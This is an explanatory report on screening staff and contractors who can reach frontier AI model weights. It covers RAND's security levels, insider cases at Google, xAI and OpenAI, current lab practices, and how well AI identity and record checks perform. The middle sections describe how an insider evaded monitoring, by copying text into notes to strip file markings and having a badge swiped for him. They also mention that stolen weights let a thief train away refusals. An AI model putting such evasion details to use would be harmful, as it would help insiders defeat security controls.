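# Using AI tools to screen personnel with access to frontier model weights

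## What does it mean to screen people who can reach model weights?

Personnel screening assesses whether an organisation can trust a person with access to something valuable, before or after hiring them. In the AI industry, this is often a set of model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model and let anyone with a copy run it. Many of the companies that train the most capable models, called frontier labs, keep the weights of their best models secret. So do compute providers (the cloud companies and data-centre operators whose machines hold or run those models). An insider here means anyone with authorised access, including employees, contractors, suppliers' technicians and outside evaluators. The term does not imply guilt.

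AI tools can help screen personnel by checking records, inferring character, looking for signs of lying or monitoring activity on company systems. Whether any of these tools could identify a future thief depends partly on what the theft would involve and who could commit it.

### Why a copy of the weights matters

Someone who steals a model's weights avoids the cost of training the model, along with the data collection and research behind it. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) cited training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, models now several generations old. It estimated that running the stolen model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is about three quarters of a word). The thief also needs computers and the model's architecture, the plan of how its parts connect, but the weights may reveal much of the architecture.

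A lab's safeguards no longer protect a model once it is stolen. Sella Nevo, who directs the RAND centre behind the study, explained why in *Sella Nevo on who’s trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). The lab can monitor what customers ask its model, but not what a thief asks a private copy. A short round of further training can also remove the refusals that the lab trained into the model.

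Once someone has copied a model's weights without permission, the lab cannot undo it. Even if the lab traces one copy, it cannot know how many others exist, and it cannot switch them off. RAND reports that by 2024 this had already happened to at least one leading model and perhaps to a second. Newer models erode the commercial value of an old copy, but Nevo replies that this helps little if the worry is misuse, because a model that could help someone do something terrible still can after its maker has released a better one.

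### Who can reach them

Some insiders can copy the weights, some can only send the model questions and read its answers, and some have only physical access to the machines. A person's job title roughly indicates which kind of access they have.

Researchers can often copy model weights. RAND notes that many common working methods, including popular software for debugging models and studying how they work internally, give the user full access to the weights. In *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres, Thiergart (2025) said that weights were sometimes still stored on researchers' own laptops and expected labs to scale that back. If a lab lets researchers use the weights only through a restricted interface, they can run experiments but cannot copy the file.

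Infrastructure and security engineers run the storage, manage the encryption keys and write the code that protects both. Many of them can copy weights directly. Others may be able to change the code that prevents copying, so RAND recommends that at least two people approve any change to that code.

A data-centre technician normally has no login to the model and can only touch the hardware. But RAND warns that physical access usually leads to access to information, even on encrypted machines, because an intruder can plant a device and wait for a legitimate user to unlock the machine. One such device, a USB cable with a hidden chip that gives an attacker remote control of a computer, costs $180.

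Cloud administrators are harder to classify. They control the machines on which a lab's model runs, and a model has to be decrypted somewhere to run, so an administrator with enough control over the machine could in principle copy it. Confidential computing, a technique that keeps data encrypted everywhere except inside a sealed part of the chip, would limit administrators to physical access to the hardware. However, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) point out in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a draft standard from a cross-industry task force, that commercial AI chips do not yet meet the standard's requirements and that chip makers' security claims exclude physical attacks.

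Contractors differ in how much access they have. A cooling engineer may touch the hardware or only the building around it. A tester may only query the model, while a consultant who configures servers may be able to copy everything on them. RAND says that no third-party service should have access to the weights at a well-protected lab. Thiergart and colleagues propose that a fully vetted employee escort every vendor in rooms that hold protected systems.

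Outside evaluators, who test models for dangerous abilities, have mostly done so by querying them. METR (2026), a nonprofit evaluator, tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1 during ten business days of remote access that included the model's reasoning. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes a broader arrangement that gives a METR team employee-like access. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), the six have company equipment, workspace and internal tools. How close this brings them to the weights depends on which employees' permissions they share. The arrangement also makes screening awkward, because a lab that vets its own evaluators gains some power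 to choose them.

The number of people with access matters as much as their roles. For a lab that wants protection against insiders, RAND suggests that no more than 20 people should be able to copy the weights. Another 50 at most could work with the weights directly on an isolated network, and 100 could run their own code on them with a cap on how much data comes out. At RAND's example cap of one gigabyte a month, one researcher would need more than eighty years to extract a one-terabyte model, though a compressed or partial copy might be useful much sooner. Some experts RAND consulted said weights cannot be secure unless the number of people with access falls to the low tens, while others thought such cuts unnecessary or unworkable.

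Nevo gave Rodriguez and Harris the example of a chief executive who gives 50 people full read access to the weights and is 98% sure that each of them won't leak. The chance that nobody leaks is 0.98^50, or about 36%, so the chance of a leak is about 64%. The 98% is illustrative, and the calculation assumes that each person's choice is independent of the others'. With the same confidence and only 20 people, the chance of a leak falls to about 33%. With 50 people and 99.9% confidence in each, it falls to about 5%. Screening is meant to raise that confidence, but 99.9% would be very hard to reach.

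### RAND's five security levels

RAND grades a lab's protection by the strongest attacker it could probably withstand. The scale runs from SL1 to SL5.

| Level | Attacker the protection should withstand |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, including hobbyist hackers and untargeted mass attacks |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic, moderate-effort attempts |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates, industrial spies and insiders such as disgruntled employees |
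| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state-backed groups and intelligence agencies |
| SL5 | The few operations to which the most capable states give top priority |

RAND explicitly leaves insiders out of SL2, though it calls them one of the biggest risks to a lab at that level. Its scale first covers them at SL3, so serious screening starts there too, with background checks for all employees and extensive screening every six months for anyone who can reach the weights or other sensitive systems.

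An insider may be acting for someone else, possibly a state. RAND lists bribery, extortion and placing trained candidates in sensitive jobs among the ways to steal weights. Recruiters can also lie about who they work for. An employee who thinks AI companies are too secretive may believe that a request for the weights comes from a campaigner for openness. Screening for disloyalty or greed could miss such a person.

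The most extensive scheme, a draft by Thiergart and colleagues, sorts every position into five tiers, from basic corporate access to custodians of the weights. Everyone fills in a long disclosure form modelled on the American government's form for security clearances, and the two highest tiers add interviews with the person and their referees. Staff are rescreened every 18 months in the lowest tier and every 13 months in the highest. This is less often than RAND's six months, but monitoring between checks is more intensive in each higher tier. The draft leaves open whether private vetting can ever be enough to stop states.

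Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*, an article on foreign employees at American labs, applies the same principle with fewer steps. Most staff would need only a check of their legal status and a search for their names on government watch lists. People who query unreleased models would face a closer look at their foreign contacts, and the few who could move raw weights would face the strictest review.

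### Before hiring, between checks and at work

Screening covers three kinds of work. Pre-employment screening examines a candidate's past to decide whether to let them in. Continuous vetting repeats automated record checks on people who already have access, so that a new arrest or bankruptcy comes to light before the next full review. Activity monitoring examines what people do on company systems and premises for signs that a theft is under way or being prepared.

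*I'm Sorry Dave* (Martin and Mercer, 2025), a paper co-written by a former head of Britain's protective-security agency, reports that most known insiders who did harm turned to it after joining. Even a perfect check on hiring day would have missed these cases, because there was nothing yet to find. Known cases may not be typical, though, because well-trained infiltrators are among the insiders whom organisations are least likely to catch.

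### What the AI tools take in and put out

| Kind of tool | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Record and identity checkers | Identity documents, court records, job and education history, watch lists | A match, a mismatch or a gap |
| Personality inference | Questionnaires, interview recordings, writing or social-media posts | Scores for traits such as honesty or narcissism |
| Lie detectors | Pulse, breathing and sweating, or voice, face and eye movements, during questioning | An estimate of whether an answer is deceptive |
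| Activity monitors | Logins, file transfers, door records, messages | An alert or a risk score |
| Language models as case assistants | Files and alerts already gathered | A summary, a ranking or a suggested next step |

Some of these outputs are easier to check than others. An investigator can call a university about a doubtful degree or ask an engineer why a large file moved at three in the morning, but can't confirm a narcissism score in the same way. Even when someone does have the trait, it is only weakly linked to theft. Martin and Mercer describe narcissism, psychopathy and Machiavellianism as associated with only a slightly higher risk of insider behaviour.

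Language models that summarise or rank cases change what a busy investigator sees first without adding evidence, and a poor summary can hide the most important fact. Martin and Mercer nonetheless see promise in this kind of work, as well as in searching large datasets before hiring and detecting unusual patterns in computer and access logs. Someone still has to decide whether to grant, refuse or withdraw access, which security professionals call adjudication.

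### How to measure whether a tool works

The base rate is the share of the screened group who are, or will become, thieves. If there are two among 1,000 staff, the base rate is 0.2%. Sensitivity is the share of thieves that a method flags, so a method that flags eight out of ten thieves has a sensitivity of 80%. Specificity is the share of innocent people that a method does not flag, so a method that wrongly flags five in every hundred innocent people has a specificity of 95%. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged people who are thieves. If a method flags 40 people and one is a thief, its positive predictive value is 2.5%.

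Research on personality tests more often reports a validity coefficient, the correlation between a test score and the later behaviour it is meant to predict. It runs from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no relationship. Squaring the coefficient gives the share of variation in the behaviour that the score accounts for, so an honesty score with a coefficient of 0.2 or −0.2 accounts for 4% of the variation in later misconduct.

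One can infer little about a tool's positive predictive value from a high sensitivity or specificity without knowing the base rate, which is presumably tiny for weight theft. Sensitivity is also hard to measure because there are too few known weight thieves to test a tool on, so any figure comes from some other kind of misconduct or from volunteers playing a role.

### The case for and against

The best argument for AI screening is that one person with the right permissions could cause an irreversible theft, some people must hold those permissions, and software can check far more records and logs than investigators can. Nevo, in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, therefore wants enhanced screening for staff with sensitive access, alongside interfaces that make the weights hard to remove. But Martin and Mercer call the evidence on what causes insider risk "flimsy" and say that practitioners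 are still struggling to find valid and reliable predictors of it. If nobody knows which signs predict theft, software that searches for signs faster will mostly flag innocent people.

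## What insider cases have AI companies faced, and how do they screen staff now?

Few insider cases at AI companies have become public. The most detailed record comes from the trial of Linwei Ding, a Google engineer, where Google's security staff had to explain to a jury what their monitoring had recorded and why they had not noticed it. Most of the other cases are known only from accusations.

### Linwei Ding at Google

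Ding joined Google in May 2019 and worked on the software that runs its AI data centres. In January 2026, a federal jury in San Francisco convicted him on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. According to the Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, he took designs for Google's own AI chips, for a network card, and for the software that joins thousands of chips into one supercomputer. A competitor could use these designs to build machines that train models. Prosecutors did not accuse him of taking model weights.

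According to the Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2024), he copied material from internal documents into the Apple Notes app on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDF files and uploaded them to a personal account. He uploaded the first 129 files on 21 May 2022, according to The Wire China, a news magazine that covered the trial. Matt Linton of Google's security team testified that copying and pasting removed details such as the author's identifier and the original folder, which Google's software used to recognise confidential files. Google's tool for tracking uploads and downloads also recorded six million events a day, so a few hundred PDFs were easy to miss.

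In early December 2023, Google's security staff noticed a later upload, in which Ding had moved 66 files to a personal account. Some contained information about employees, and the staff worried that he might be planning to poach colleagues. On 8 December an investigator, Bradley Fuller, questioned Ding, who was in China, by video. Ding said that he had kept the files as evidence of his work and wasn't looking for another job. He signed a statement that he had deleted everything, and Fuller closed the case. By then Ding was running his own startup in Shanghai and had moved more than 14,000 pages from his work laptop to his personal account.

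Three weeks later an outsider told Google that Ding had pitched the startup to investors in Beijing. Google suspended his access to its internal network about an hour after the tip, searched his past activity and found the uploads from 2022 and 2023. The evidence had been in its logs for up to 19 months. The FBI searched Ding's house on 6 January 2024, the day before he was due to fly to Beijing on a one-way ticket.

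A background check on Ding in 2019 would probably have found nothing concerning. He had a master's degree from the University of Southern California and had worked for two established American chip-design companies. The warning signs came later, and Google could not see some of them. He began exchanging private messages with a Chinese recruiter in August 2020, and in June 2022 a Beijing startup offered him the job of chief technology officer.

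Before a trip to China in late 2023, Ding gave his badge to an intern and asked her to swipe it so that he would seem to be in the office. Prosecutors wrote that Google's systems were supposed to raise an alert when an employee's badge and network connection appeared in different places, but The Wire China reports that Google failed to flag this. The intern testified that colleagues often swiped badges for one another after Google required staff to return to the office, so such an alert might have flagged many people who were just working from home.

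Ding also installed a voice-changing program on his work laptop the day before a startup incubator was due to phone one of his referees, a Google vice-president whose email address, prosecutors said, Ding had faked. In October 2023 he registered his company in Shanghai, and in late November the incubator published a write-up of his pitch. A regular search for employees' outside businesses might have found either one before the tip arrived. Nicholas Eftimiades, a former American defence intelligence official, called Google's work on insider threats in this case "horrific". That criticism seems fair for the first inquiry, when Fuller had a suspect and a log of his uploads but took Ding's word for the rest. It's less fair for the earlier period, when each sign had an innocent explanation and nobody had a reason to connect them.

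On 20 August 2026 the trial judge, Vince Chhabria, threw out Ding's convictions on all seven espionage counts and upheld the seven for theft, as Reuters reported in *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). Chhabria found too little evidence that Ding knew or intended that China's government would benefit. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026) quotes him as writing that none of Ding's colleagues in China appeared to be affiliated with the government. According to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*, he described the theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble". Google's monitoring still missed it for a year and a half.

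On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one year minus a day in prison and two years of supervised release, and ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution. He also fined Ding $2,500, according to Miller (2026) in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, or $25,000, according to Business Today (2026). Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. His lawyers argued that the files were personal notes, and prosecutors offered no evidence that he had forwarded them to anyone.

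The ruling matters for screening because the Justice Department had presented the case as the first conviction for AI-related economic espionage, and it is now a case about an ambitious employee who used his employer's secrets to start a business. A check for ties to a foreign government might have found little before late 2023, when he courted state-owned companies and applied to a talent programme run by a Shanghai district.

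### Engineers who leave for a rival

In August 2025 Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, filed a civil suit against an engineer who had resigned to join OpenAI. xAI alleged that shortly before resigning he had copied trade secrets behind its Grok model from his work laptop to a personal system, and that he had renamed files and deleted logs to hide the copying. It also alleged that he had sold about $7 million of xAI shares. The company said that it discovered the copying when it reviewed its security logs about two weeks after he left, and that he then admitted in writing to taking files.

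The copying was a much better warning sign than the share sale, which would have been a weak one because startup employees often sell shares for ordinary reasons. According to xAI, its logs recorded the copying, but nobody acted on them until the engineer had left.

An older case shows how long a company can go without knowing that someone plans to leave. In an indictment, the Department of Justice accuses a former Apple engineer of stealing secrets from the company's self-driving car project. He had broad access to the project's databases. Prosecutors say he accepted a job in November 2017 with the American subsidiary of a Chinese company that was also developing self-driving cars. He resigned more than four months later, in April 2018, and didn't tell his supervisor in the exit interview where he was going.

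Employers can restrict someone's access or watch their downloads more closely once they give notice, but that would have come too late for much of what these engineers allegedly did. Ding accepted a job at a Chinese startup in 2022 and had taken the trade secrets long before he resigned from Google on 26 December 2023. Two days after resigning, he tried to open a series of internal documents, including some he had no permission to see.

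### The recording device at OpenAI

On 30 September 2026 OpenAI staff found an audio recorder wrapped in toilet paper behind a television in an executive conference room in San Francisco. It was plugged into the television's USB port. The Justice Department has charged an OpenAI engineer with using or trying to use a device to intercept conversations. According to the department's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026), he had worked at OpenAI since July 2025 and had no authority to enter the room. The charge, which has not gone to trial, carries up to five years in prison.

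*FBI says an OpenAI engineer used his wife's AI chatbot* (Gioino, 2026) describes the evidence in an FBI agent's affidavit. The room had no camera when the device was installed, but cameras elsewhere in the building showed the engineer near the room on ten days in September. By 5 October, OpenAI and the FBI had put a camera in the room, and it filmed him looking behind the television that day. Security staff also searched a bag he had left in a printer room and found his identity card and a second recording board. It isn't clear that the first device recorded anything. OpenAI copied its memory card but could not recover or decrypt any of the files.

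AI appears in the court papers mainly as a source of evidence against the accused. According to the affidavit, someone used a chatbot account linked to the engineer's wife between 24 and 30 September to design a "continuous audio recorder" with an encrypted memory card. Prosecutors say it was the engineer, and they have not charged his wife. About six weeks earlier, he had allegedly asked an AI agent meant for OpenAI staff which meeting rooms held six or more people and where the company usually met outside partners. He also used an internal AI tool to find documents about executives' visits to Saudi Arabia, according to a court filing cited in AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026). The same article reports that he was in regular contact with a member of the Saudi royal family who was trying to recruit him for a new AI venture.

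OpenAI describes a larger role for AI in the investigation. In a statement quoted in *FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of placing recording device* (Tucker, 2026), the company said it had used its models "to understand the device and where it had come from" and had identified the employee who planted it. The statement doesn't explain what the models did. They might have identified the hardware, searched the logs for a suspect, or both. Gioino and the Justice Department describe a case against the engineer based on camera footage, the bag and chatbot records. That evidence doesn't establish how much AI helped to find him, so AI's role remains OpenAI's claim.

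It is unclear whether OpenAI could have spotted the plan earlier. The alleged questions to its internal agent came weeks before the device, and the company evidently kept a record of them. However, a question about rooms for six people looks like the start of a meeting invitation. Questions about executives' trips to Saudi Arabia are more unusual for an engineer, but they could also come from curiosity or a wish to help. Fortune asked OpenAI whether the prompts had triggered an alert before staff found the device, but had received no answer when it published Gioino's article.

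The accused's lawyer disputes the broader claim of espionage. In a motion quoted by Bot Mutiny (2026), a news site summarising a CNBC report, the defence said that prosecutors had admitted finding no new evidence that he was stealing trade secrets, and called the idea that he was a Saudi agent "speculation". Prosecutors replied that the defence wrongly presumed their investigation was complete. A magistrate judge allowed his release on a $1 million bond on 24 November, and prosecutors have since asked a judge to return him to custody because of his ties to Saudi Arabia, according to KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy*.

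### Has an insider ever taken frontier weights?

None of these cases is known to have involved frontier weights. OpenAI said it had no indication that the engineer in the recording case had improperly accessed or taken weights, source code or customer data.

Weights have leaked, but from people the developers had given them to. In March 2023, someone posted the weights of Meta's LLaMA online about a week after Meta began sharing them with approved researchers. In January 2024, Arthur Mensch, chief executive of the French lab Mistral, said an employee of an early customer had leaked an older Mistral model. Neither lab was guarding those weights the way frontier labs now guard their best models, and screening Mistral's own staff would not have stopped a customer's employee.

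The public cases are weak evidence that insiders rarely steal weights. Google learned the extent of Ding's theft only because he advertised his startup on stage and someone told the company. An insider who copied weights for an intelligence service would not draw attention that way, and a lab that discovered such a theft might not announce it. A full set of weights is a much larger file than Ding's PDFs, though, so a lab has a better chance of noticing the transfer. The public cases mostly involve documents, so they may be a poor guide to how someone would take a model.

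### Five kinds of insider

The people in these cases had different motives, so they would have shown different warning signs. Planted agents take a job in order to steal, so checks before hiring are more likely to catch them than other insiders. None of the accused in the cases above fits that description, but Anthropic has told investors that people apply to it under false identities.

A recruited or coerced employee joins honestly and later starts working for someone else. Anthropic warns in its filing to investors that competitors and state-backed groups could pressure its staff after they join. Prosecutors have not charged the engineer at OpenAI with acting for Saudi Arabia, but he would belong in this category if they could show that he was. Checks repeated after hiring might find sudden money or new foreign contacts, if these appear in records the employer is allowed to see.

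Most publicly known cases involve departing employees who take work to a rival or a startup. Ding did this, and xAI and federal prosecutors accuse the other two engineers of the same thing. Such employees may account for a smaller share of all cases, because a company that loses secrets to a competitor has someone to sue and a business reason to do it, while a company that loses them to a spy may prefer to say nothing. They are also hard to identify by character, because wanting a better job is normal and most people who want one don't steal anything.

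In 2024, OpenAI dismissed two researchers over alleged leaks. A leaker may act on conscience, passing on information because they think the public or a regulator ought to have it. Such a person may have no debts, criminal record or offer from a rival, and may score well on an honesty test. Searching for dissatisfaction with the company might find them, but it would also flag many colleagues who complain through the proper channels.

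A careless employee can help an insider without meaning harm. Ding's intern swiped his badge as a favour, which helped to hide his absence. She testified that he never told her he was going to China to raise money for a startup. An assessment of her loyalty would not have revealed this risk, but a badge system that checked who was holding the badge could have removed it.

Someone can also change from one kind of insider to another. Ding took copious notes from his first day at Google, long before he had a startup that could use them. An assessment that classified him correctly in 2019 would have been wrong by 2022.

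### What the labs do now

AI labs disclose little about how they vet staff. Constantin (2026), in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*, summarises a Financial Times investigation based on company statements and accounts from people familiar with the companies' plans. The Reuters story published by AsiaOne relies on five people who know OpenAI's practices and on the company's replies. The table separates what the companies have confirmed from what only unnamed sources have told journalists.

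| Measure | Lab | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| "Strict" personnel vetting, access controls and insider-risk monitoring | Anthropic | Company statement, in Constantin |
| Recruits from US intelligence for "internal risk" jobs watching its own staff | Anthropic | Unnamed source, in Constantin |
| FBI veteran as head of corporate security since August 2025 | OpenAI | Named appointment, in Constantin |
| Hiring from the CIA | OpenAI | Unnamed source, in Constantin |
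| Turnstiles, "tented spaces" and separate areas for public and private meetings | OpenAI | Unnamed source, in Constantin |
| Model weights kept out of the main code store | OpenAI | Company statement, in AsiaOne |
| A quarter of production engineers moved to security work in August 2026 | OpenAI | Unnamed source, in AsiaOne |
| A building for its Superintelligence Lab that other staff cannot enter | Meta | Unnamed source, in Constantin |

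Anthropic's word "strict" is hard to evaluate because in its statement the company doesn't say which records it checks, how often it repeats the checks, whether contractors face the same ones or how many people fail. Outsiders therefore can't tell from the statement whether Anthropic meets RAND's recommendation to rescreen people with access to weights every six months.

Most of the other measures limit where people can go or what they can open, rather than judge their character. At Meta, even senior vice-presidents need prior approval to visit the Superintelligence Lab. This approach is attractive after the Ding case because access limits work equally well against spies, departing employees and careless colleagues. But it has limits, since the engineer accused of bugging OpenAI's conference room had no authority to be in it.

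Several former OpenAI employees think the company was slow to limit access. Staff began raising concerns before the launch of ChatGPT in 2022, according to the AsiaOne article, and some concluded that management cared more about keeping up with competitors. Anyone who could open the main code repository could see details of many projects unrelated to their own work. Its size and disorder may once have deterred thieves, but AI agents can now search it. Will DePue, a researcher who left in April 2026, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security". OpenAI responded that it invests heavily in protection against insiders and that its recent actions show its security programme "doing its job". It also said it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict access controls.

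Wide access also makes screening harder. If every engineer can open something valuable, the lab has to vet all of them to the same standard or accept that it will know little about some of them.

### AI in the search for leakers

The Information, a technology news site, has reported that OpenAI uses a special version of ChatGPT to look for employees who talk to the press. Security staff reportedly give the model a news story containing inside information. The model can search internal documents and staff messages, and it suggests where the information came from and who had access to it. This report relies on an unnamed source, so it is weaker evidence than OpenAI's public statement about the recording device, in which the company said that its models had helped to identify an employee.

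A tool like this investigates a known leak instead of predicting who will leak next. This is easier because the security team already knows that someone passed on a particular fact, and the model only has to narrow down the list of people who could have known it. But if 200 employees read a memo and one of them described it to a journalist over dinner, the logs may contain nothing that distinguishes the leaker from the other 199. The model might rank someone highly as a suspect because they read the memo twice or complained about its contents. Staff who know that the company searches their messages after every news story may also stop writing down their concerns, including those that managers would want to hear.

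### Cloud companies and data centres

Google develops AI models and also rents its AI chips to other companies, including Anthropic. Ding worked on the software that runs those chips, so his case also shows how a large compute provider monitored its staff. According to the 2024 indictment, Google logged file transfers, badge use and network addresses, and both automated tools and human analysts examined the results. It restricted sensitive documents to staff who needed them for their work, told employees to report remote work from abroad, and limited network access for those travelling to China, Iran or North Korea. The system was strong as described, but prosecutors had a reason to present it that way, because information legally counts as a trade secret only if its owner took reasonable measures to protect it.

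The big cloud companies publish short descriptions of their background checks. Amazon's cloud business says it runs criminal checks where the law allows, in proportion to a person's job and access. Google says it verifies education and past employment and may add criminal, credit and immigration checks. Microsoft says it repeats its check every two years for staff in certain cloud jobs. Colocation companies, which rent out space and power for customers' own machines, often point to certification under ISO 27001, an international security standard that calls for background checks proportionate to the risk. A lab can learn from the certificate that a data centre has a screening process, but not whether that process would catch anyone who posed a risk.

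The best-known controversy about screening at a compute provider concerns Microsoft's "digital escorts". In July 2025 ProPublica, an American investigative newsroom, reported that Microsoft was using engineers in China to help maintain cloud systems for the US Defense Department. The engineers lacked the clearance to access the systems directly, so they gave instructions to escorts in the United States, who had clearance and entered the commands. ProPublica found that many escorts did not have the technical skill to tell whether a command was harmful. Microsoft said within days that it had stopped using engineers in China for this work.

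The escorts had passed the government's screening, and there was no suggestion that they were disloyal, but they couldn't judge what they were typing. The vendor escorts that the draft SL5 standard proposes would have the same problem if they didn't understand the vendor's work.

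## How does AI check a person's identity and history, and how well?

A background check is meant to confirm that applicants are who they say they are and have done what they say they have done. Investigators used to do this by inspecting documents, phoning former employers and searching court files one at a time. AI tools can do much of this work in minutes and repeat it as often as the employer likes. They are good at comparing faces but worse at spotting forged ID cards, and they easily mistake one person for another with the same name.

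### Checking the document and the face

In a remote check, the applicant photographs an identity card and then takes a selfie. Software looks for signs of forgery on the card and compares the two faces. It also runs a liveness check, which tests whether the camera is pointing at a real person or at a mask, a printed photo or a screen.

Software checks identity documents faster than a human examiner and doesn't get tired, but it has less information to work with. An examiner with the card in hand can check its ultraviolet ink, raised print and materials, according to *From Forgeries to Foundation Models* (2026), a survey of document fraud. Software that works from a phone picture has to handle blur, poor lighting and compression. Its typical errors are accepting a good forgery and rejecting a genuine but badly photographed card.

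The US Department of Homeland Security tested commercial products on all of these tasks in its 2025 Remote Identity Validation Rally.

| Task | Products tested | Products that met the minimum standard for stopping fraud |
|---|---|---|
| Rejecting fake identity cards | 7 | 2 |
| Telling the card's owner from a similar-looking impostor | 16 | 7 |
| Liveness check with no action by the user | 12 | 1 |
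| Liveness check that asks the user to do something | 6 | 3 |

Most of the document checkers did badly. The department tested seven products on genuine cards from Maryland and California and on fakes that its investigators' laboratory helped supply. Only one product met the minimum standards for both accepting genuine cards and rejecting fakes, according to Biometric Update's *DHS RIVR results suggest most ID document validation disastrously ineffective*. Another rejected 0.6% of genuine cards but accepted 13.8% of the fakes. A third rejected more than 97% of genuine cards and still accepted over 10% of the fakes.

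Fraudsters can also try more than once. If every attempt had an independent 13.8% chance of success, someone who submitted 20 fake cards would get at least one accepted about 95% of the time (1 − 0.862^20). The real figure is probably lower because similar forgeries tend to fail for the same reason, but an applicant who needs only one job can keep trying after many failures.

Face matching went better. The department compared 1,632 volunteers' selfies with identity documents, according to Mobile ID World's *DHS RIVR Tests Selfie Verification and Liveness Detection on Consumer Smartphones*. Ten of the 16 products met all its minimum standards, though three failed to recognise the card's real owner more than half the time. Impostors demographically similar to the card's owner raised the median product's false-match rate 11-fold, according to Biometric Update's *RIVR results show targeted selfie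 biometric spoof attacks divide the field*. Testing with similar impostors is more realistic, because a buyer of stolen identities can choose one that suits their age, sex and appearance. Shufti, one of the best performers, reported 50 false matches in 250,000 such comparisons, or one in 5,000. Federal guidelines for most government identity checks allow one in 10,000, according to *Position* (2026), a paper on age-estimation software.

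Liveness checks varied more. The best product that required no action from the user missed 1.7% of attacks, according to Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable*. One product that did require an action stopped every attack but wrongly rejected about 6% of real people.

### Matching records to the right person

After confirming a name, the software searches for records under that name and estimates which ones belong to the applicant. It can compare spellings, addresses and dates across far more databases than an investigator has time to check. Its typical error is attributing a stranger's record to the applicant.

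Zhang Wei is one of the most common names in China, where roughly 300,000 people write it with the same two characters. Other Chinese surnames and given names also become "Zhang" and "Wei" in Latin letters, so the table below assumes that 600,000 people share the spelling. It also assumes that their birth dates are spread evenly over 50 years, that one in 50 comes from the applicant's home city, and that one in 100 has a court record. The table shows how many strangers' court records a search for an applicant named Zhang Wei would then return.

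| What the search matches | Other people who fit | Strangers with a court record |
|---|---|---|
| Name in Latin letters | 600,000 | 6,000 |
| Name and year of birth | 12,000 | 120 |
| Name and full date of birth | 33 | 0.3 |
| Name, full date of birth and home city | 0.7 | 0.007 |

The full date of birth narrows the search most, but many sources don't include it. A news story about a fraud trial might give only a name, an age and a city. In this example, about 240 people would fit that description and two or three of them would have a court record, so a match would be weak evidence against the applicant. Names also go in and out of fashion, so the year of birth narrows the search less than the table suggests.

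Requiring every detail to match causes the opposite error, missing records that do belong to the applicant. If each of three details has a 3% chance of being wrong or misspelled in a record, a search that requires all three will miss about 9% of the applicant's records. Transliteration makes this worse, because the same Chinese surname is usually spelled Zhang in Beijing, Chang in Taipei and Cheung in Hong Kong, and Mohammed has many spellings in Latin letters. Software can allow for these variants, but then it returns more records that belong to other people. Employers can reduce both errors cheaply by asking applicants for their name in its original script, any former names and their past addresses.

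### Searching for a past and for foreign ties

The next step is to search court files, company registers, sanctions lists and scientific publications. AI helps most here with records in foreign languages. A language model can read a Korean patent or a Chinese company filing that an American investigator would have to send to a translator.

People raised abroad often have thin records in the databases that an American employer can search. Someone who moved from Lagos to California at 25 has no American school record and a short credit history. If the software finds nothing, it may have had no relevant records to search, but a careless report might present the result as a clean record or a suspicious gap. A useful report would list the sources searched and the countries the tool could not cover. An impostor who has stolen an American's identity may have a much fuller file than an honest immigrant,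 because the victim's schools, addresses and jobs are all real.

Some employers also want to know about an applicant's links to foreign governments, armies and universities. Software can map these links from the applicant's co-authors, funders, past employers and business partners. A model can read all of the applicant's papers and look up every co-author's institution, whereas an investigator might read five papers.

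The typical error in mapping an applicant's contacts is to treat a connection as a sign of loyalty. A researcher with 20 papers and eight different co-authors on each has 160 direct contacts. If each contact has as many, the map reaches up to 25,600 people in two steps, and in a field as international as AI, some of them will work at institutions that worry an American security officer. A stronger sign is something the applicant should have disclosed but didn't, such as a directorship or a paid post at a foreign university. An investigator can ask about that and check the answer. A map made at hiring also can't show ties formed later. Linwei Ding, for example, registered his Shanghai company more than four years after he joined Google.

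### The written summary and its risk rating

Finally, a language model can turn the results into a few paragraphs and a rating such as "medium risk". The Intelligence and National Security Alliance, an American association of security agency staff and contractors, says AI can help connect scattered data and present "potential risk narratives". But its *Recommendations when Using AI in Insider Risk Management* (2025) warns that AI can misread behaviour, and advises treating the output as support for a human decision.

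An AI summary saves an investigator hours of reading, but it may contain false statements. The model might combine two people called Zhang Wei into one, or write that a court convicted someone when it had dismissed the charge. These mistakes are harder to notice in fluent prose than in a list of search results. In its terms for schools, Anthropic tells customers not to rely on factual statements in its models' outputs without checking them independently.

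The risk rating is even less reliable. "Medium risk" means little unless someone has compared past ratings with what people later did, and too few people are known to have stolen weights to make that comparison. Labs would do better to have the model link each statement to a record, and to require a reviewer to open that record before rejecting anyone. Applicants are often the quickest to notice that a record belongs to someone else, which is one reason some laws require employers to show them the report.

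### North Korea's fake applicants

The best evidence on fake applicants comes from North Korea's remote-worker schemes. A programmer working for the North Korean government, usually abroad, applies for a remote job under a stolen or borrowed American identity. The employer mails a laptop to an American address, where a paid helper keeps it on and installs software that lets the programmer control it remotely. Investigators call a home full of these laptops a laptop farm.

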